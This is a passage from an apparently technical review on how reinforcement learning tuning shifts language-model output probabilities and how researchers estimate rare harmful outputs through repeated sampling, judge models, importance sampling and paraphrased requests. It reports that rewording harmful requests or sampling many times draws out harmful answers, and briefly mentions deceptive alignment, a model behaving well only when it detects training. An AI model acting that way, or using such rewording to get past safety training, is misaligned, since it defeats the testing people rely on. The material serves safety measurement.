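| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% | 88% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 100% | 90% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 48% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0% | 88% | 41% | 100% |

On the leg-counting task, the tuned model, ProRL, solved 30% of the questions within two attempts and no more through 1,024. On power functions, the base model solved every question within 32 attempts, while ProRL stopped improving at 8. On both tasks, ProRL solved questions within its first few attempts, and any it had not solved by then remained unsolved after a thousand.

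Guessing could inflate the base model's results here too, because the program checks only the final answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a few wrongly accepted answers can matter at large sample sizes. Guessing is much less plausible in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. ProRL still lost 21 problems and gained 10 on one programming benchmark.

The losses grew during training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. On olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

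Supervised training on the same material can avoid such losses. Wu and colleagues trained another model on one dataset in two ways. Supervised training on worked solutions kept or raised the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the model trained with DAPO solved 41% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36% after supervised training. With 256 attempts, it solved 55%, compared with 67% after supervised training and 63% for the base model.

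Some answers became rarer after tuning even though they would have earned the full reward, so the tuned model's low probabilities are not simply the base model's probabilities reweighted by reward. The experiments do not isolate the cause, but mechanisms described in the previous section may explain it. Reinforcement learning seldom samples a rare correct answer and so seldom rewards it, while squeezing and changes to shared weights can still lower its probability.

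### Whether training reaches anything new

ProRL, which supplied two of the models above, was originally evidence for the opposite view. Mingjie Liu and colleagues published it in 2025 as a method for unusually long reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they argued that prolonged training can make some problems reachable that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Four of those researchers later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, whose results support part of this claim. ProRL solved some questions that its base model had missed, but it missed several times as many that the base model had solved.

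Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* to test only for new successes. They started with about 54,000 school-level competition problems and removed those that were ambiguous, easy, or had listed answers that stronger models could not reproduce. They then drew 1,024 answers per problem from each of a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The test for each base model consists of the problems it never solved in those attempts.

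| Tuned model | Training | Problems the base model missed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 66% |

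Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the gains from reinforcement learning modest, and the lowest figures may overstate them. If the base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of the first 1,024 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. The base model would therefore probably solve a few of its unsolved problems if given another 1,024 attempts, even without reinforcement learning. The result for Skywork is harder to explain this way. The test also cannot detect losses, since it contains no problem that the base model had solved.

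Clearer evidence of expansion comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled all of the base model's training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a", applied one at a time. The network had to reduce a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens of output. On harder problems, even the shortest solution with one rule per step exceeds this limit, so the network needs shortcuts that its original training never demonstrated, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

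The test had 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included no problems that hard. Reinforcement learning first strengthened the single-rule steps that the model knew from its original training. Shortcuts that merge several successive steps later overtook these, and shortcuts that apply independent rules at once emerged after that. By the end, most of the merged steps were ones the model had used earlier in training.

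The same group repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the output limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. The output limit is an artificial source of difficulty, so these experiments show that expansion is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training.

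The tilting formula is consistent with such gains but conflicts with the losses. With β = 0.1, tilting can make a rare correct completion up to 22,000 times as likely, which is enough for an answer with a probability far below one in a thousand to appear regularly in samples.

### Conditions that favour gains or losses

The choice of training problems seems to matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, divided a mathematics dataset by how often a 3-billion-parameter model solved each problem. They trained separate copies of the model on the easy problems, the hard ones and the full set. The table gives pass@128 on three tests.

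| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems roughly preserved the range of problems the base model could solve, while the other two choices reduced it. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell on the tests as a whole but kept rising on problems the base model had never solved, so the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones.

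They argue that this explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. A test mostly shows forgetting when the base model already solves nearly every question, and mostly shows gains when the model solves almost none and so has little to forget. This fits ProRL's mixed record on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, but the evidence in the table comes from one small model, and training on hard problems beats no training by at most about one point.

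Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, limits exploration. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to it at various points. When they applied it directly to the pre-trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. When they first trained the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

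This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Yue and colleagues used for their main mathematics comparisons had also gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and the range of problems they could solve still narrowed. The base models in those comparisons often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models, so a test that stops at 32 attempts could end before the base models overtake them.

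### Missing from the samples

A correct answer to any of the lost questions may still have a nonzero probability. On the dice task, for example, ProRL's base model solved none of the questions with four attempts at each, about half with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. By the usual 95% bound, a question with no success in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Sampling settings can also hide answers to which the network still assigns some probability. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose that after the temperature adjustment, the base model gives a wrong token a probability of 94% and the right one 6%. The cut-off keeps both. If training changes these figures to 96% and 4%, the cut-off removes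 the right token, so it never appears in the samples even though its probability fell by only a third.

It is unclear how many of the lost questions this explains. ProRL's final answers were more concentrated than its base model's, but its token choices were on average more spread out, which should make the cut-off less severe.

Perplexity allows a more direct check, because it measures the probability a model gives to a particular text without any sampling. It is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a mean of one half. Wu and colleagues took solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to AIME questions and computed their perplexity under both models. For questions that only the base model had solved, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. At those perplexities, a 1,000-token solution becomes about 10⁹⁶ times less likely, but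 its probability remains above zero. For olympiad questions that only ProRL had solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

The chance of solving a question is the sum of the probabilities of all its correct solutions, so one solution's probability is a poor guide to it. Still, these measurements show that correct reasoning became less likely without being truncated, in a model whose reward favoured correct answers. Neither a low reward nor absence from a thousand samples is therefore enough to work out how much probability an unwanted behaviour has left.

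## Measuring harmful outputs by repeated sampling

To count harmful answers, researchers need a judge, usually a language model that scores how far an answer helps with a harmful request. They can then sample a tuned model thousands of times and estimate the probability that it still gives a harmful answer.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues measured harmful outputs by repeated sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, including one that asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests contains a jailbreak, wording designed to get around safety training.

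Each of five small, safety-trained open models answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The judge gave every answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
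|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1 to 56.

Part of the rise may come from switching from greedy decoding to sampling, rather than from drawing more answers. But in a smaller test in the same paper, with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, 5% of requests got at least one harmful answer from Phi-4, 11% from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% from Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the increase therefore came between 100 and 10,000 samples.

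Which model looks safer also depends on the number of samples. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B at 100 samples and better at 10,000, and Angell and colleagues report that the ranking reverses at around 1,000. There are probably more requests that Qwen2.5-7B answers harmfully about 1% of the time, and more that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully about 0.01% of the time.

The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a per-prompt harm probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in that many samples. At 10⁻⁴ the chance is 63%, and at 10⁻³ it is almost 100%. The column is therefore roughly the share of requests whose harm probability is at least 10⁻⁴. If the judge's labels are correct, about three quarters of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B are in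 this group.

### What a count of zero means

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests in 10,000 samples per request. If the probability of a harmful answer to a request is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A count of zero therefore puts p below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, but doesn't show how far below or whether it is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the count is almost always zero for both.

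If all n sampled answers to a request are harmless, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n. To get the bound below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion harmless answers to that request. The bound also applies to only one request at a time. If 100 requests each had a harm probability of exactly 3 × 10⁻⁴, about five of them would show no harmful answer in 10,000 samples per request.

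One genuinely harmful answer is enough to refute truncation, but no finite number of harmless answers can prove it. A softmax model gives every answer a probability above zero, so sampling is useful mainly for estimating how large the probability of a harmful answer is. Small counts give poor estimates. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Ten harmful answers give an interval of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, which is much narrower relative to the estimate.

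Ordinary safety tests use far fewer answers. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a harmful-answer rate of zero for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 700 harmful questions. With one answer per question, this result is compatible with an average probability of a harmful answer of up to 0.43%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave the smaller Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in their original wording, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. When the model answered each request once, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. When it answered each request 100 times, the loosest method found at least one harmful answer for every request, and the strictest found one for 50% of requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put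 the figure at about 42%. They suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but call this a hypothesis for further study.

### Errors by the judge

The loosest method counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, so it counted incoherent text as harmful. Better judges make fewer such errors, but repeated sampling gives them more chances to make one. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to have given one for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each.

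A judge's false alarms matter more than its misses. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the estimated harm probability is half the true one, which is too small an error to confuse 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁸. False alarms set a minimum probability below which the judge cannot measure harm.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges with human labels on 1,040 responses, 48 of which people labelled harmful. The table shows four of the judges.

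| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Even the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.6% of the harmless responses. At that rate, if one of 10,000 answers were harmful, the classifier would wrongly flag about 60 others. However, the responses in this comparison came from attempts to break the models' safeguards, and a plain refusal is easier to judge. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses.

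The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how often the StrongREJECT judge can have wrongly flagged that model's answers. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about one in 50,000 answers would have left fewer than 82% of requests unflagged. But a rate of one in 50,000 would also be enough to explain all 56 flagged requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate would have to be about one in 7,400 to explain all the flagged requests, which were 74% of the total. The counts alone cannot rule this out, although it would be a strange coincidence if the judge's errors followed the models' greedy results so closely.

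For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers rated 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but the counts fit its other figures.) Most of the outputs came from attacks that distort a model's text, and some of those attacks tried up to 10,000 variants per request and kept whatever the judge flagged. The 22% therefore can't simply be applied to direct requests.

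The same paper found that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. That result partly reflects the selection, since one judge had already flagged every output and the easy refusals were missing. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that a model has failed. If each flag had a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one of ten flags was right. But the flags are not independent, because the judges were consistently wrong about some kinds of request.

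The measured success rate also depends on the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Using the same scores from 1 to 5, *What Counts as Attack Success?* reported a success rate of 4.6% when it counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when it counted only the top score. In the study by Angell and colleagues, one answer that scored 0.75 first warned that forging a passport is illegal, then gave general steps "for educational purposes". People may disagree about how harmful such an answer is, so the 74% should not be read as the share of requests for which a model gave expert help.

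### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still measures probabilities around 10⁻⁴ poorly. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from an altered model that was more prone to harmful outputs, then corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer:

estimated harm probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

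Here x₁ to x_k are the k answers sampled from the altered model, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to answer x. The judge supplies h(x), which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model produces a thousand times more often than the original gets a weight of one thousandth. On average, dividing by q(x) cancels the altered model's preference for harmful answers, which leaves the sum of p(x) over all harmful answers, the original model's harm probability.

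Suppose a model has only one possible harmful answer to a request and gives it with probability 0.0001, while the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct value. The typical error is about 9%. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Matching the 9% error would take about 1.25 million answers from that model.

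In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because a model has many harmful answers and the alteration does not raise all their probabilities equally. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched their 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also found more requests with a non-zero harm probability in 500 samples than plain sampling found in 1,000.

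They also tested importance sampling on sycophancy (such as agreeing too eagerly with a user's opinion) and on inventing facts, using 20 harmless but leading prompts for each. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send messages to a chatbot cannot use it in this form. It can also magnify the judge's errors. In the example above, an ordinary refusal has a weight of 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. If the judge mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 1.25/500 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the true harm probability.

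### Estimates too small to check

Some of the estimates from importance sampling are extremely small. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would take about 200 billion answers on average to produce one harmful answer.

Even for a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples are a weak check, because the typical error of the estimate is as large as the probability itself. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), plain sampling needs about 100/p samples to estimate a probability p with a typical error of 10% of p. That is a million samples at p = 10⁻⁴ and ten million at p = 10⁻⁵.

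When Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling, they left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. This was unavoidable on a logarithmic scale, but it skews the comparison for the rarest cases. A request with a true harm probability of 10⁻⁵ is included only if plain sampling produces a harmful answer, and the plain-sampling estimate is then at least 10⁻⁴. A correct estimate from importance sampling would therefore look at least ten times too low. The agreement between the methods is good evidence that importance sampling is accurate for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, but weak evidence for those below 10⁻⁴.

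Very small estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful answer to a request, A with probability 0.00009 and B with probability 0.00001. The altered model produces B with probability 0.2 but A with probability only 0.0002. A then has a 90% chance of never appearing in 500 samples, in which case the estimate includes only B and is near 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In the other 10% of cases, A usually appears once with a weight of 0.45, and the estimate rises to about 0.0009, nine times the true value. The average over many repetitions is correct, but most single estimates are far too low.

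The formula requires the altered model to give every harmful answer a probability above zero. Any softmax model does, but the example shows that this is not enough for an accurate estimate. An estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² may be right for the kinds of harmful answer that the altered model produced, but omit another kind that Phi-4 is far more likely to give. An estimate of exactly zero doesn't prove truncation. It also doesn't provide the 3/n bound that a count of zero gives in plain sampling, because the samples came from a different model.

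Other estimators for rare events have similar problems. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in very small transformers. Some earlier methods often returned exactly zero because their search found no case of the event, and another tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu measured the chance that a random input makes a given token the most likely next one, so their results concern rare inputs rather than rare answers to a fixed prompt.

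Parulekar and Liu's own method and the one in *SCARCE* both reach a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵, such a method can find the tenth of cases closest to the event, then the closest tenth of those, and so on for five stages. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100,000 samples instead of ten million. They too estimate a rate over a population of requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed output distribution and samples from it after tilting it towards the rare property. Its experiments concern the readability of simple stories, so the method's accuracy for harmful answers is still untested.

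### Rewording a request

More efficient estimates allowed Angell and colleagues to test how much the wording of a request matters. They asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each request 25 times, without telling it to get around safeguards. Grok-3 refused for four requests, which left 309. Here are the estimates for two of these requests and for the most harmful paraphrase of each.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
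|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone for their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the right-hand column alone would exaggerate the effect, but most of it remains in fresh plain samples. With 100 answers per request on a subset of 100 requests, switching from the original wording to the most harmful paraphrase raised the share of requests with a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

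Some of the paraphrases don't keep the exact meaning of the original. In one original, the user wants to dispute a credit card charge to "trick" a shop into a refund. The paraphrase drops that word and asks for help to proceed legally. If a model answers the paraphrase more readily, that is partly because the request is milder. Angell and colleagues consider the paraphrases generally equivalent, and the wordings behind the table above are very close to the originals.

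The xenophobia example shows that testing a single wording can greatly underestimate the risk. If users chose evenly among the 25 paraphrases, Phi-4's average harm probability would be at least 0.19/25, or 0.76%, which is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. The risk to users who ask in their own words therefore depends mostly on the most harmful of the common wordings. Angell and colleagues also use such estimates to forecast the highest harm probability among untested requests.

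Such differences between wordings are consistent with the tilting formula. If Phi-4's reference model was equally likely to answer both wordings harmfully, the reward gap between harmless and harmful answers would have to be about 12β smaller for the paraphrase. Training that generalises unevenly from one wording to another could also produce such differences. The measurements don't include the models before tuning, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

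### Comparing models before and after tuning

Researchers need the harm probability of the same request before and after tuning to measure how much tuning shrank harmful answers. Angell and colleagues measured only tuned models. If half of the base model's answers were harmful, a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ after tuning means that tuning divided the odds of a harmful answer by about 10,000. If only 2.5% were harmful, tuning divided the odds by about 260. Under the tilting formula, the reward gap would be 9.2β in the first case and 5.5β in the second.

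Both starting points are realistic. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three models on 200 harmful requests before and after tuning. Before tuning, a Qwen model already refused 97.5% of the requests, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. Tuning raised all three rates. The paper suggests that developers now filter their pre-training data or include examples of safe behaviour in it, so some of a tuned model's safety may come from pre-training. Refusal rates are only a rough substitute for harm probabilities, because an untuned model that doesn't refuse may produce useless text.

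One experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* tracked the probability of harmful output exactly throughout tuning, with no sampling error and no model as judge. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, on the single prompt "This man is a". They counted an answer as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words, and limited answers to two tokens so that they could add up the probability of every bad one.

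Standard reinforcement learning reduced this total quickly at first and then hardly any further. The slowdown fits the 1/t pattern derived earlier. When a second model searched for low-reward answers and training directly reduced their probability, the total fell much lower, with almost no difference in average reward. The network could therefore go below the level where standard training had plateaued. The experiment is still a toy case, with one prompt and a definition of harm that a program can apply.

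*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the variety of a larger model's answers, but not their harmfulness. It compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions, sampling ten answers to each at temperature 1. It grouped similarly worded answers together, and the average number of groups per question fell from 9.3 before tuning to 3.6 after. The share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. Tuning clearly concentrates the distribution, but a question with ten matching answers could still have a 26% chance of producing a different one on the next sample.

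### Models that reason before answering

All the models that Angell and colleagues tested answer directly, whereas many newer systems first write out a long chain of reasoning. This reasoning might help a model recognise a harmful request, or lead it to answer one it would otherwise have refused. There is little evidence on this from repeated sampling. *SafeTune* (2026) drew three answers to each of 137 harmful prompts from several very small models. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, a reasoning model, gave harmful content for 8 prompts, compared with 10 for Llama 3.2 1B and 102 for Qwen3.5 0.8B. For a prompt with three harmless answers, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, so the comparison provides no information about rare answers.

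Importance sampling extends to reasoning models in principle. Angell and colleagues describe a version that samples the reasoning and the answer together, computes the probability ratio over both, and shows the judge only the answer. Long texts make this difficult because the ratio p(x)/q(x) is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. If the logarithm of each factor varied independently by about 0.1, the weights of different outputs would typically vary by a factor of about 4 over 200 tokens, but by more than 1,000 over 5,000 tokens. A few outputs would then dominate the estimate, and the advantage over plain sampling could disappear unless the altered model stayed very close to the original.

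## From small probabilities to failures at deployment

A small residual probability matters more as a model gives more answers. If every answer has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, a million answers contain one harmful answer on average. The chance of at least one is 63%. More than a third of batches of that size contain none, and about a quarter contain two or more. A billion answers contain about a thousand harmful ones, and a batch with none is practically impossible. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one failure as roughly equal to the expected number of failures, but this approximation holds only when both are far below one.

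### The volume of a large service

The table uses 3 billion ChatGPT answers a day, or about 1.1 trillion a year. ChatGPT received 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by the middle of 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. In August 2025 OpenAI put the figure above 3 billion, according to *OpenAI*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr. It is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI also reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

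| Average harm probability per answer | Harmful answers per day | Harmful answers per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 1.1 million | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 | 1,100 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.003 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 0.011 | 1.1% |

The probabilities in the first column are averages over all traffic, most of which gives a model no opportunity to cause harm. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for something harmful, and the model complies with one in 10,000 of those requests, the average is 10⁻⁸, or 30 harmful answers a day.

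A failure rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it is per answer, per conversation or per user, and over what period. With 700 million weekly users and 3 billion messages a day, the average user gets 30 answers a week. If each answer has a 10⁻⁶ probability of being harmful, about 0.003% of users receive a harmful answer in a week, and about 0.16%, or 1.1 million people, do in a year.

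### Harms that add up and harms that must not happen once

Some failures do little damage each time, such as a rude reply or a bug that the user soon finds. Their total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm of each. Cutting the failure rate by 90% therefore cuts the total harm by about 90%, whatever the starting rate, so a developer can weigh each further reduction against the effort it takes.

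Other failures are so grave that even one is unacceptable, so the chance of at least one matters most. At 3 billion answers a day, reducing the probability of harm per answer from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ prevents 99% of the failures, but at least one within the year is still almost certain. To keep the yearly chance to about 1%, the developer would need to reduce the probability per answer to about 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming that by plain sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ answers with no harmful ones among them, or about 300 years of the service's traffic.

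Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training cannot be relied on to make a catastrophic behaviour rare enough, because a system may process far more inputs in deployment than in training. Reinforcement learning reduces the probability of rare completions slowly, which supports their argument.

Most people who receive a dangerous answer by chance will not act on it, but someone who wants one can keep asking. If each attempt has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a dangerous answer, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of getting at least one. At 10⁻⁶, it takes about 690,000. Shrinking the probability raises the number of attempts needed, but only truncating it to zero would make repeated attempts useless.

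### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

The same average harm probability can describe very different models. Suppose a service receives a million distinct prompts a day, each once, and gives one harmful answer a day on average. Every prompt might have a harm probability of 10⁻⁶, or one prompt might always get a harmful answer while the others never do.

If harmful answers are spread evenly across prompts, a tester who picks 1,000 prompts at random and samples 1,000 answers to each has a 63% chance of finding one. If they all come from a single prompt, the chance falls to 0.1%, because the tester has to pick that prompt, and sampling more answers to the others doesn't help.

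The concentrated model is also more sensitive to changes in what people ask. If the bad prompt spreads online until it makes up 0.1% of traffic, harmful answers rise from one a day to about a thousand. The even model's rate of harmful answers would stay the same whatever the mix of prompts. But a developer who finds the bad prompt can fix the concentrated model by dealing with that prompt alone.

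Real models seem closer to the concentrated case. Angell and colleagues estimated harm probabilities for Phi-4 that varied by a factor of more than ten billion between requests. To predict failures, a developer therefore needs to know how harm probabilities are distributed across prompts, especially how high the highest ones are.

### An earlier statement of the problem

In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center set out the problem of estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes/no property when the prompt is drawn at random from a given distribution. Their model always picks the most likely token, so the prompt determines the output, and the only randomness is in the choice of prompt.

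The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each combination of model and distribution, the researchers measured the true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random prompts, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

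Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the token and correct for the search by importance sampling. Two others don't need to find such a prompt. The better of these, called quadratic logit decomposition, records the network's last internal vector for each sampled prompt and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, although being uncorrelated does not guarantee this.

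The search methods gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simple bell-curve fit did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that do not search. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They also mention deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it detects signs of training. The inputs that trigger bad behaviour might then be very hard to find by search.

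They acknowledge that a single forbidden token is an unrealistic failure, since a developer could filter it out. Their prompts also consist of independently drawn tokens, unlike real requests. The experiments test estimation methods under controlled conditions and provide little evidence about how often a deployed chatbot fails.

#### Which errors cost more

An estimate that is ten times too low is usually more dangerous than one that is ten times too high. Wu and Hilton scored their methods with a loss of t − log t − 1, where t is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no developer would have in practice.

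Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their staged method beat the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency might make it a reasonable choice for an audit for catastrophic failures, but less suitable for a team with limited time to investigate alarms.

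### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a few hundred test prompts to predict how a model would respond to tens of thousands of others. They started with the per-prompt harm probability, which they call the elicitation probability, because its values on test prompts are informative about untested ones. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

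They define three measures of risk for a deployment with n prompts:

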